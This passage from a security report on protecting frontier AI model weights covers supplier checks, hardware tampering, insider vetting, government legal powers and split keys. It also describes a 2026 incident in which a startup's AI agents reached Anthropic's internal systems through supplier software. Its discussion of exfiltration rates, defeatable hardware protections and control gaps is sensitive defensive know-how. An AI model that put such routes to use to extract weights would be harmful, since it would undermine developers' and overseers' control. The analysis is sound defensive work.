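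The SL5 draft therefore begins with the suppliers. A developer keeps an inventory of them, ranked by how critical their products are, and assesses each one continuously. Under the NIST guidance that the draft builds on, these assessments cover foreign ownership, control or influence, and whether the supplier can assess its own suppliers. Subcontracts must also include the developer's security terms, with checks extending to fourth- and fifth-party suppliers. Outside engineers who develop critical components get sensitivity levels like those of the developer's own staff.

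Ownership checks work poorly against an owner who hides carefully. In 1970 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and its West German counterpart secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines. More than 120 countries bought its products, many of which were weakened so that the two agencies could read the messages. The CIA's involvement lasted until 2018, and the full story became public only in 2020. A check also cannot rule out a government later compelling an honest supplier to cooperate, which the next section covers.

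Acceptance testing checks the product rather than its maker. The draft requires developers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. Testers confirm that the server's main processor cannot read the accelerator's protected memory, and that the accelerator can prove its identity and rejects unsigned firmware. Critical hardware is also physically inspected before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. Inspection matters because attackers can tamper with hardware in transit. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden show NSA staff opening parcels of network equipment, installing implants and sending the parcels on.

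Whether testing a sample of devices reveals tampering depends on how many the attacker altered. Suppose a developer buys 100,000 accelerators and tests 300 at random, using a test that always detects an altered one.

| Altered accelerators | Chance that a sample of 300 includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% |
| 100 | 26% |
| 10 | 3% |

The developer would have to test about 26,000 accelerators to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of ten altered ones. A patient attacker who needs only a few compromised machines would therefore alter only a few. The table also assumes that testing an altered accelerator will reveal the alteration. The draft's tests confirm that security features work as specified, but a backdoor that reacts only to a secret signal would leave those features working normally. Sampling is much better at finding a design flaw or a batch of counterfeits,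 because these affect many devices at once.

Using different suppliers limits the damage if one is compromised. The draft pairs encryption devices from different makers, as described in the previous section, so if one has a backdoor, the other still encrypts the data. The draft takes this idea from the NSA's "Rule of Two".

Different brands may still share a weakness. Two manufacturers could buy the same chip or use the same encryption software, so the developer has to check their suppliers too. Both manufacturers could also secretly serve the same customer. In 2020 the Swiss broadcaster SRF reported that Omnisec, a competitor of Crypto AG, had also sold manipulated devices.

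Supplier diversity is hard to achieve for AI accelerators. A developer could buy from Nvidia, AMD and Google, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced chips that all three design. If the market does not offer enough suppliers, the draft calls for other measures to compensate. It mentions a US government programme of trusted chip factories, which is open to private companies only if they are working on a government contract.

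### The intrusion at Anthropic in October 2026

Suppliers also matter when their products connect to the developer's systems. In October 2026, Cathedral, a US security startup founded by former members of the Department of Government Efficiency, told Anthropic that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems. The agents exploited weaknesses in other companies' business software. Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, reports that the agents took less than 12 hours to find paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages.

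Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a limited set of its sales, human resources and IT systems, with data that included business contacts and some basic account records. It said they had not reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights. It also said the researchers had earlier spent several days trying to breach its own software without success.

According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the *Washington Post*'s reporting, Anthropic said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. The company disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed a fix, and it found no sign that anyone else had used the weaknesses.

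In a draft report, Cathedral described the incident as evidence of a serious gap between new methods of attack and the defences of important US technology, and called it a "wake-up call" for American companies. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security. The work took place under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, and Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said it had followed good research practice and minimised its access to data.

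Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed the report for the *Post*, thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He said outside applications connected to company systems are a difficult risk for everyone, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

The incident is good evidence that a supplier's product can be an easier way in than the developer's own software, since the same team failed through the developer's software and succeeded through the supplier's product. It is weak evidence about how well the weights were protected, because the researchers limited what they touched and so did not show how far a thief could have gone.

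A patient attacker could still use the data that Cathedral reached. Salary records and job offers can help a recruiter find employees who feel underpaid, and messages about advanced models may contain research ideas. The most direct controls are limiting what each outside application can read, switching off connections that nobody needs, and keeping business systems separate from those that hold weights. The security team can use an inventory of suppliers to decide which applications to start with.

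### How long intruders stay hidden

Mandiant, Google's incident response business, reported that intruders in the cases it investigated in 2024 had gone unnoticed for a median of 11 days, down from 416 days in 2011. The fall is due partly to better detection and partly to ransomware, because criminals who demand money have to reveal themselves.

Spies stay in networks much longer. In September 2025, Google reported that suspected Chinese hackers had gone undetected for an average of 393 days in a campaign against US law firms, technology companies and others. In February 2024, US agencies announced that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon had kept access to some critical infrastructure networks for at least five years. These figures cover only detected intrusions, so they may understate how long the most skilled intruders stay.

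These cases are consistent with RAND's statement that most advanced groups persist for years before discovery. But the study RAND cites for this is about how long zero-days stay secret, not how long intruders go undetected.

At one megabit per second, an intruder could send out about 119 gigabytes in 11 days. That can be enough to steal a model, since it is slightly more than RAND's cautious estimate of the effective size of a one-terabyte model. In 393 days, the same connection could carry 4.2 terabytes.

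### Finding and removing a hidden intruder

RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for frequent compromise assessments, in which investigators assume that someone is already inside and look for traces. Instead of waiting for an alarm, as in most monitoring, they search for unexplained accounts, programs that start by themselves, logins at odd hours, and connections to unfamiliar addresses.

These searches depend on old records. A company that deletes its logs after 90 days will have no record of how an intruder got in a year ago. For this reason, Google often could not determine how the hackers first got in during the 393-day campaign. The hackers also preferred devices such as network appliances, which usually cannot run security software. A developer that expects patient attackers therefore needs to keep its logs for years and monitor devices that its usual tools cannot inspect.

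SL3 also requires frequent comparisons with a gold image, a trusted copy of how a system should look. Software hashes each file and reports any that differ. This can expose a backdoor that no antivirus program recognises, because the check detects any changed file. It can miss malicious code that exists only in memory or firmware, and it can't detect changes an intruder made before the company created the gold image.

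Investigators who find an intruder and remove the malicious files they know about may leave others behind. Erasing the machines and rebuilding them from known-good images is safer. Some developers might do this on a schedule, so that even an undetected intruder has to break in again each time. But rebuilding doesn't always work. In 2023, hackers got so deeply into email security devices made by Barracuda that the company told affected customers to replace the hardware.

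The developer also has to change its passwords and cryptographic keys, because an intruder who copied them could return through the normal login. It has to rebuild the machines first, or the intruder can copy the new keys. Some systems keep accepting the previous key for a while, so after the SolarWinds attack the US government advised affected organisations to change certain keys twice in quick succession.

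Regular key rotation limits how long a stolen key is useful, even if nobody notices the theft. In 2023, hackers linked to China read US officials' email using a Microsoft signing key created in 2016. A US government review board found that Microsoft had stopped rotating keys of that type in 2021 and could not establish how the hackers had obtained this one. However, a thief who copied both the encrypted model weights and the old key can still decrypt that copy after the developer rotates the key.

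### Screening people more than once

A background check looks for warning signs that exist on the day of the check. PERSEREC, the US Defense Department's research centre for personnel security, studied convicted American spies and found that most had no intention of spying when they took their jobs. Debt, resentment or an approach by a foreign service came later. Repeated screening can catch such changes.

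The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires regular checks on staff, every 18 months for the lowest tier and every 13 months for the highest. If a problem arises at a random point in the cycle, the next scheduled check comes an average of nine months later for the lowest tier and six and a half months later for the highest. The draft also requires a new check when someone moves to a more sensitive role or when monitoring turns up a warning sign.

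Slides by the US Department of Energy's Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security describe the government's change from reinvestigating personnel every five to ten years to continuous vetting, in which automated checks of records run at intervals from daily to annually. Intelligence Community News' *Closing Insider Threat Gaps* calls the old method a "point-in-time investigation". According to the US government's *PV Admin Transition Report* (2025), the entire national security workforce is now enrolled in continuous vetting. A private company can run checks as often, but it can't match the government's access to records.

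Frequent checks of records work best against people who get into trouble, which a well-prepared candidate may never do.

### What vetting has caught and missed

Foreign states have had mixed results placing candidates. Glenn Duffie Shriver, a US citizen, took about $70,000 from Chinese intelligence officers who wanted him to get a government job. He failed the State Department's entrance exam twice, then applied to the CIA in 2007. The CIA never hired him, and the authorities arrested him in 2010 after he lied about his contacts during the screening. The screening worked, though one of the world's best-informed intelligence agencies was running it.

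Ana Montes had already agreed to work for Cuba when she joined the US Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985. She passed a polygraph test in 1994 and stayed at the agency until 2001. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, passed polygraphs in 1986 and 1991 while he was spying.

Private employers do worse at vetting. North Korea has placed large numbers of IT workers in Western companies under false names, mostly to earn money for the state. An Arizona woman who was sentenced in 2025 to more than eight years in prison had helped them use the stolen identities of 68 Americans to get work at 309 US companies. Many of those companies presumably ran ordinary background checks, which would have returned the clean record of a real person.

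KnowBe4, a US company that sells security training, hired one such worker in 2024 after four video interviews and a background check. He began loading malicious software as soon as his company laptop arrived, and the security team noticed and isolated the machine within about 25 minutes. Vetting had failed to identify him, and the team caught him through monitoring only because he acted at once. If he had been willing to do honest work for two years first, the team would have had nothing suspicious to detect during that time.

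A check at hiring also can't find contacts that an employee makes later. This may apply to the engineer accused of planting a recorder at OpenAI, described in an earlier section. Yildirim reports allegations that he was in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, and that the FBI is exploring whether he meant to pass information to the Saudi government. He had worked at OpenAI for more than a year by then.

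### Can a check answer someone who is willing to pass it?

A one-time check can stop attackers who are in a hurry or can't build a convincing cover, including most criminals and probably some states. It can't reliably stop an attacker who knows roughly what the check involves and will behave well until it is over. It also can't reliably stop a software maintainer who writes good code for two years before adding malicious code, or a company that sells untampered chips until it wins a large contract.

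Repeating the same check on an employee may add little, because a cover story that defeats a questionnaire once will probably defeat it again. Suppose each check has a 20 percent chance of exposing a planted employee. Five independent checks would expose that person 67 percent of the time, but with five rounds of the same questionnaire, the chance could stay close to 20 percent. Later checks add more if they use different methods or new information, such as a tip from a government or a colleague's report.

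The SL5 draft applies this principle to data. Thiergart and colleagues require outside data to stay in a separate area until automated screening clears it, because hidden instructions or examples could sabotage a model trained on it. They admit that current screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers, so the developer records which version of the detector examined each item and can scan old data again when detection improves. Developers could treat software and stored hardware samples the same way, since tools available in 2028 may easily detect a backdoor that nobody could recognise in 2026.

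The other approach is to limit what trusted people and equipment can do. Under a two-person rule, a planted engineer who passes every check still cannot copy the weights alone, and a backdoored server cannot send data faster than its cable allows. Waiting does not weaken these limits, but it does give the attacker time to find an accomplice or finish a slow transfer.

Controls introduced late have to deal with compromises that already exist. If a developer activated SL5 in six months and relied on the draft's normal schedule, only about 46 percent of staff on the 13-month cycle and a third of those on the 18-month cycle would be due for a new check in that time. To keep an old compromise out of the new defences, the developer would have to screen the remaining staff ahead of schedule, rebuild its machines from trusted images and replace its keys before moving the weights in.

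## What can a developer do about the legal reach of governments?

A government can order someone to hand over the weights, so it may not need to break in or plant a spy. The order could go to the developer, the company that runs its data centre, or a supplier. RAND's analysis of states, however, mostly assumes that a foreign government would steal the weights in secret.

### Why an order looks like ordinary work

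Access logs, approval rules and alarms catch people who do something the company has not authorised. They don't help when the company obeys a legal order, because the company has then authorised the copying. The chief executive tells the security team to comply, an engineer requests the copy, and a colleague approves it, so the log shows a valid request made and approved by authorised people. A slow network connection doesn't help either, because the company can send the weights on disks by courier.

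Some orders also forbid the recipient from talking about them. If the order goes to a cloud provider, the developer may never learn that someone copied its files. If it goes to the developer, managers may have to give the engineer who makes the copy a false or vague reason for it, which makes it harder for staff to object.

Criminals can exploit the same procedure. Bloomberg News reported that Apple and Meta gave customer data in 2021 to hackers who had forged emergency requests from the police. A developer can guard against this by sending every order to a small legal team, which confirms it with the issuing authority using contact details the team already has. The team can also refuse informal requests and challenge orders that go beyond the law. These measures stop impostors and officials who exceed their powers, but they don't stop a valid order.

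### Four legal powers

The following laws give governments different kinds of power over companies. None mentions model weights, and how each would apply to weights is largely untested.

| Law | Who can receive an order | What it can require | Secrecy | Ways to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US CLOUD Act (2018) | Email, cloud and similar providers under US jurisdiction | Disclose customer data they control, wherever they store it | A court can forbid the provider from telling the customer | Ask a court to cancel or change the order |
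| US Defense Production Act (1950) | Any company the president finds capable of the work | Put government orders first, accept contracts, or supply goods and services on set conditions | No general secrecy rule | Sue, probably while complying under protest |
| China's National Intelligence Law, Article 7 (2017) | All Chinese organisations and citizens | Support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work | Recipients must keep the secrets they learn | Complain to a higher authority |
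| UK Investigatory Powers Act, technical capability notices (2016) | Telecommunications operators, including foreign ones that serve UK users | Build or keep the ability to provide data, which can mean removing encryption the company applied | Recipients may not reveal a notice without permission | Ask the minister for a review, or go to a special tribunal |

The CLOUD Act grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the Department of Justice asked the Supreme Court whether a US provider must obey a warrant for data it had chosen to keep abroad. Congress settled the matter before the court ruled. The resulting section of the U.S. Code, *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, covers data in a provider's "possession, custody, or control", inside or outside the United States.

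If a French developer stores its weights on servers in Frankfurt rented from a US cloud company, US investigators could probably use a warrant to get the files from that company, even though the developer and the servers are outside the United States. The US CLOUD Act doesn't require a provider to decrypt data when the provider has no key, so the developer could protect a stored copy by encrypting it before upload and keeping the key to itself. For weights on a US developer's own machines, investigators would use an ordinary search warrant or subpoena.

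The CLOUD Act also allows agreements under which foreign authorities can send orders directly to US providers. According to the text on govinfo, the US government's publishing site, a foreign government may not use these orders to target US persons or anyone in the United States. Such orders would therefore be a poor way for a foreign state to get a US developer's weights.

China's Article 7 is much broader and vaguer. Another article lets intelligence agencies ask organisations and citizens for necessary help, and people who obstruct the agencies can be detained for up to 15 days, or prosecuted in serious cases. Lawyers disagree about how far the duty extends. The Chinese company Huawei gave US regulators a legal opinion that the law doesn't oblige companies to install backdoors. Donald Clarke, a US scholar of Chinese law, replied that the exact wording matters little if companies can't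 realistically refuse the government. His argument seems more relevant to a developer choosing a supplier, who needs to know what the supplier would do under pressure.

### What the Defense Production Act could compel

*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) divides the Act's main power into two parts. The first, which the government uses regularly, lets it put its orders ahead of other customers'. For an AI developer, this would mean giving the government access to the same model as everyone else, but sooner. The second part goes much further and lets the government allocate materials, services and facilities, and make companies accept contracts. The government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

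The main legal question is whether the government is asking for an existing product or a new one. The Act's regulations normally let a company reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have a reasonable case for demanding an existing model without the developer's contractual restrictions, but a weaker case for making the developer retrain the model without its safeguards.

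A demand for the weights would raise the same question. A developer that sells only access to its model could argue that it has never offered copies of the weights as a product. The government could answer that the model already exists and that the Act lets it set the conditions of supply. An earlier part of the Act let the president requisition property outright, but that power expired in 1953.

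Refusing an order is risky because wilful disobedience is a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. Rozenshtein expects a company to comply under protest and immediately ask a court to block the order temporarily. Getting that block can take days, so a company that had to hand over its weights first might win too late to keep them from the government.

The Act can also make companies provide information. The Biden administration used it to require reports on training, safety tests and model weights, under an executive order that the government later rescinded. Such reports don't contain the weights, but details of how a company protects the weights would help a thief who got hold of a report.

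Most of these powers expire unless Congress renews them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, they were due to expire on September 30, 2026, and a proposed law would extend them by five years. A draft stopgap bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included a shorter extension. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the stopgap became law in September and funds agencies until December 11, which is probably also the Act's new expiry date. If the Act lapses, the government cannot issue new priority contracts until Congress renews it, as the law firm Haynes Boone explained after an earlier lapse.

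### Apple and the UK notice

In January 2025, the UK government secretly gave Apple a technical capability notice, according to press reports the following month. Apple's Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature, encrypts customers' cloud backups with keys that Apple does not have, so Apple couldn't read those backups even if a court ordered it to. The government wanted Apple to create a way to read them.

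Apple stopped offering the feature to new UK users in February and challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. The government wanted to keep even the basic facts of the case secret, but the tribunal refused in April. In August, the US director of national intelligence said the UK had agreed to drop its demand. News organisations reported in October that the UK had issued a new notice, this time limited to British users' data.

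The Apple case shows that when a company has made itself unable to hand over a key, a government can still order it to change the product. Apple could respond by withdrawing one feature from one country, and its own government supported it. An AI developer in a dispute with its home state might have neither advantage.

A UK notice requires a company to be able to provide communications and related data, which the authorities need a separate warrant to collect. It is not an obvious way to obtain weights. But a developer that offers a chatbot in the UK may count as a telecommunications operator and could receive a notice about its customers' conversations. Changing its systems to comply could also make the weights less secure, for example by adding a new route into the servers that run the model.

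### The US actions of 2026

Even without taking a copy of a model, a government can stop its developer from using or selling it. The United States did this to Anthropic on June 12, 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from accessing two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees.

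Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards and make it find software flaws. Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor and that weaker models could find the same flaws. The company also said that the letter containing the directive gave no details of the security concern.

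The controls ended on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity. The company's own list of commitments is broadly similar but adds earlier government access for testing. The Next Web also mentions a possible fear that a China-linked group might reach Mythos, citing anonymous sources, but Anthropic's accounts do not mention it.

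Law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model and notes that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department's role. None of these accounts describes a demand for the weights.

In a separate contract dispute, the Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a meeting on February 24 at which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He threatened to designate it a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from defence work, or possibly to use the Defense Production Act to make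 it provide its services without the restrictions.

President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company under two laws. On August 27, the California court ruled one designation unlawful and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a Washington appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on September 25. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

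The public record therefore shows a threat to compel service, a ban on foreign users and an attempt to cut off customers, but no seizure of weights. A court can undo restrictions on access more easily than a seizure. Anthropic could restore access to its models within a day of the controls ending. If a government had passed a copy of the weights to other agencies or contractors, the copy would be much harder to recover, even if a court later ruled the order unlawful. Getting such a ruling could also be slow, since the August one took six months.

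Seizure of a model's weights and a ban on its sale call for different defences. Encryption and careful key storage can make weights harder to seize, but they don't let a company keep selling a model after its government bans it. A developer can prepare for a ban by keeping older models available and knowing which staff and customers an order would affect.

### Testing the choices against three governments

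The host state is the country where a copy of the weights is located, and the home state is the country where the developer has its headquarters. A supplier's state is the home country of a company the developer depends on, such as a cloud provider or chip maker. One country can be all three, as the United States often is for US developers.

| Choice | Host state | Home state | Supplier's state |
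|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every copy in the home country | Removes foreign hosts | No protection | Little effect |
| Own and staff the data centre | Can still enter the site | No protection | Removes the cloud provider, but not the chip maker |
| Keep the keys in another country | Protects stored copies | Little protection if the developer controls the keys | Protects stored copies from a cloud provider |
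| Use only staff from outside the host country | Fewer people to pressure | No protection | Little effect |
| Exclude investors linked to foreign states | Less influence through ownership | No protection | Less influence through ownership |
| Add contract terms on government orders | Cannot override the law | Cannot override the law | May bring a warning or a legal challenge |
| Use hardware that cannot export weights | Strong if the tamper protection works | Strong until the state orders a change | Weak if the state can compel the hardware maker |

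Most of these choices do little against the developer's home government because it can give orders to the people who control everything else. Suppose a US developer moves its only copy of the weights from Virginia to Norway. US officers now need Norway's help to enter the building, but a US court can still order the company's executives to bring back a copy. Norway also gains the power to search the site and give orders to its staff.

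To escape most US power, the developer would have to move its headquarters, executives and owners as well. Norway would then be both the home state and the host state, so the developer would have exchanged most of the US government's reach for Norway's. The United States would still have influence through any US cloud company or chip maker the developer used, and over employees who were US citizens or had stayed in the United States.

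The developer's home government might also block the move. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries. It announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, but a later government could introduce a similar one.

Renting servers abroad can expose a developer to the legal reach of the supplier's home government without removing it from any other government's reach. In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Microsoft France's legal director whether he could guarantee that US authorities would never obtain French citizens' data from the company without French approval. He said he could not, but added that it had not happened. A European developer that wants to exclude the United States would need a provider that no US company controls, and would probably still run US-designed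 chips.

Ownership gives a state another way to apply pressure. A state fund with a board seat could ask for information or press for a data centre in its own country. The supplier ownership checks discussed earlier miss owners who hide well. Home states also invest, as when the US government agreed in August 2025 to take a stake of about 10 percent in Intel, whose processors provide one of the main forms of confidential computing.

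### Staff and contracts

A host state can coerce local employees in the ways described earlier. Running a foreign site remotely reduces the number of people within the host's reach. Some workers still have to be on site to replace failed disks and repair cables, so the developer should give them no keys or login access.

Nationality is a poor guide to loyalty. China's law applies to all its citizens, but a rule against hiring Chinese citizens would exclude many people who have never had contact with an intelligence service, and foreign agencies can recruit citizens of any country. US law also restricts discrimination by citizenship in hiring. A developer's own government can also suddenly bar foreign staff, as the June directive showed, and a developer whose security team depends on a few foreign engineers might then have to defend its weights without them.

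Contracts can require a cloud provider to warn the developer about government orders, challenge them in court, and return or delete data when the contract ends. These terms don't override a law that requires secrecy or disclosure. The Defense Production Act also protects companies from paying damages for complying with it, so a developer couldn't recover its losses from a supplier that obeyed.

Contracts are especially weak if the customer is a government. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual. The company couldn't enforce them technologically or directly see how the military used its model. A developer that supplies a copy of its model to run on a government's own systems should assume that only the government's willingness to respect the contract, or a court, will limit what happens to the copy.

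### Keys in several countries

A developer can encrypt its stored weights and keep the key outside the host country. If that country's government seizes the disks, it cannot read the files. This works well for backups, which may sit unused for months.

Keeping the decryption keys abroad works less well for a model that is answering questions, because the servers need the decrypted weights, and a host government that controls the building can use the cheap physical attacks on confidential computing described earlier. A developer could make each server request a new key from abroad every day and refuse those requests if the host government took over the site. The government would then have to extract the weights before the servers lost power or erased them.

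The supplier's state could attack the same system through the chip maker. A processor trusts code that its manufacturer has signed, so a government might order the manufacturer to sign a version that leaks the weights. The FBI tried something similar in 2015 and 2016, when it asked courts to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. Rozenshtein notes that one federal magistrate refused the request, but he thinks the Defense Production Act would give the government a stronger legal basis than the older law the FBI used.

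Splitting the key between countries makes it harder for one government to obtain. If five custodians in five countries each hold a share, as in the split-key method described earlier, a government can obtain the key only by getting enough shares. But it can also block access to the weights by making enough custodians withhold theirs.

| Shares needed to recover the key | Countries needed to obtain it | Countries needed to block it |
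|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

In general, if any k of n shares can recover the key and each is held in a different country, k governments acting together can obtain the key, and n − k + 1 can block its recovery. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so requiring more shares makes the key harder to seize but easier to block. If all five shares were required, any one of the five governments could lock the developer out of its own backups.

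The countries must also be independent of one another. Custodians in the United States, the UK and Australia offer less protection than the table suggests, since those governments cooperate closely on intelligence. And if all five custodians work for the same company, its home state can order the chief executive to tell them to comply. To prevent this, the custodians would need to belong to separate organisations with a right to refuse, but then the developer would no longer fully control its backups.

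Split keys don't protect copies that are already in use. A home state could ignore the backups and order the developer to copy the weights from a running server.

### Making compliance impossible

The strongest design would prevent even the developer from exporting the weights. RAND's proposed hardware module, described earlier, is meant to do this. If it worked, a company ordered to hand over its weights could truthfully reply that it had no way to comply.

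Developers can't yet buy such a module, and it would not protect the snapshots and research copies that exist before someone loads the finished weights into it. A government could issue its order during that period. It could also do what the UK did with Apple and demand a different design for the next model.

The drawback of this protection is that the developer couldn't move the weights to new hardware when the old modules wore out, unless it had kept another copy or built in a way to transfer them, which a government could then order it to use.

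Deleting the weights after a court has demanded them is a bad plan in most countries, because it can be a crime. Hardware that erases its secrets when someone tampers with it is legally safer, because it reacts to every intruder in the same way and nobody has to decide to disobey. Even so, a court might punish a company that knowingly let the hardware destroy what the company had to preserve.

### The Gulf data centres

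In May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced plans for a 5-gigawatt campus of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi. Its first large project is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. The partners expected the first 200 megawatts to open in 2026. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company Humain has similar plans, including a 500-megawatt data centre for the US developer xAI.

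The US government attached conditions. When it announced the campus, the Commerce Department said American companies would operate the data centres and offer American-managed cloud services. In November 2025, the department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. Neither government published the full terms with these announcements.

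For a US developer with a copy of its weights in Abu Dhabi, the UAE is the host state. The UAE also has influence over the builder, G42, because G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is the country's national security adviser. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that he also chairs, invested in OpenAI in 2024. The United States is the developer's home state, and the operators and the chip designer are also based there.

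The requirement that Americans operate the site makes it harder for G42's staff to copy the weights during ordinary work, and the reporting rules are meant to stop chips from reaching China. Neither prevents the Emirati authorities from entering the building or detaining someone who works there. The United States loses little of its power, since it can give orders to OpenAI and Oracle at home. Building in Abu Dhabi therefore puts the weights within reach of both governments.

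The United States also has leverage over the UAE, which needs many more chips for its planned cluster. If a GB300 and its cooling take about 2 kilowatts, 35,000 of them use about 70 megawatts, or 7 percent of the planned cluster's power. The UAE would probably lose access to more chips if it stole a model. But that risk deters theft only while the UAE values future chips more than the weights, and only if the United States would find out.

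A developer could reduce the potential loss by running only older or smaller models in the Gulf, keeping its most capable unreleased models at home, and holding the keys for stored copies outside the UAE. Customers in the region would then get less capable AI, which may not fit the commercial purpose of a 1-gigawatt site. To offer its best model there, the developer has to trust either the host or tamper protection that the SL5 draft found inadequate in current chips.

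### The case for lawful access

Some people think that developers should not try to put their models beyond their own government's reach. Courts and police need evidence to investigate crimes, and a company that builds systems to defeat every order decides for itself which laws apply to it. If AI becomes as important to defence as its developers expect, unelected private executives would have power over national security.

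The appeals court's majority accepted a version of this argument. According to Defense News, the majority worried that an overly restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but a supplier of critical technology creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, the acting attorney general called the decision a "resounding victory for military readiness" (Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*).

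Anthropic accepts part of this case. In its June statement, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The disagreement is about who decides and how, which a developer's security team can't settle with encryption.

Governments can achieve many legitimate aims without a copy of the weights. Officials can test a model through a restricted interface, order a company to stop selling it, or ask for priority service. The best reason to want a copy is independence, since a military that relies on a company's servers could lose the model during a war. The developer could meet that need by installing a copy on the government's own secure systems. The California court found that Anthropic had no access to its models once the military deployed them in a national security system.

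Each copy of the weights that a government holds is another target for the attackers in the earlier sections. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that have suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security. A developer that has to supply its weights, or chooses to, can reasonably ask the government to protect them at least as well as the developer does. It can also set up a documented process for lawful orders, with legal review and approval by several people, so that it can comply with valid orders without letting an official obtain the weights by privately asking a friendly employee.

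## Where do these controls overlap, conflict or leave gaps?

A developer that adopts controls one at a time may duplicate protection, weaken one control by adding another, or leave a route to the weights open. Comparing every control with every attacker attribute helps find these problems.

### The full mapping

The table below covers ten kinds of control from the previous four sections. A control is marked strong against an attribute if it would usually stop an attacker whose only advantage is that attribute. It is marked partial if it delays the attacker, makes the attack more expensive or works only in some circumstances, and absent if it has little or no effect. The marks are judgements based on the evidence in those sections. Neither RAND nor the SL5 draft scores controls this way, and someone else could reasonably move some marks by a step.

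| Attribute | Access limits | Two-person rules | Vetting | Hardening and isolation | Output limits | Confidential computing | Guarded rooms | Supplier checks | Searches and rebuilds | Split keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | Partial | Partial | Absent | Strong | Strong | Partial | Absent | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Resources | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
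| Existing access | Strong | Strong | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Absent | Absent | Partial |
| Patience | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Absent | Partial | Partial | Partial | Absent |
| Physical reach | Absent | Partial | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Strong | Partial | Absent | Partial |
| Legal reach | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial | Absent | Partial | Absent | Partial |

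"Hardening and isolation" includes installing updates promptly, keeping codebases small and using air gaps. "Searches and rebuilds" means hunting for hidden intruders, reinstalling machines and changing keys. "Split keys" are shares of a key held in different countries.

No control directly reduces an attacker's resources. A defender can't take away the attacker's money or staff, but can make the attack more expensive. Suppose a theft would cost $600,000, and a two-person rule forces the attacker to bribe a second employee for another $600,000. The total of $1.2 million exceeds the $1 million budget of RAND's OC3 category, but it is only about 0.1 percent of the $1 billion available to OC5.

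Isolation gets a strong rating against technical skill, despite the USB malware described earlier, because a skilled hacker with no helper on site and no time to wait would probably fail.

Output limits get three different ratings because their effect depends on the attacker. A skilled attacker can't send the weights out faster than the limit allows, but a patient one can copy them out slowly, and someone with physical access can carry them out on a disk.

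Confidential computing is marked absent against physical reach because the cheap hardware attacks described earlier can defeat it. It is marked partial against legal reach because a cloud company ordered to hand over what it can read would have only encrypted data to give, but a government that enters the building could use the same hardware attacks.

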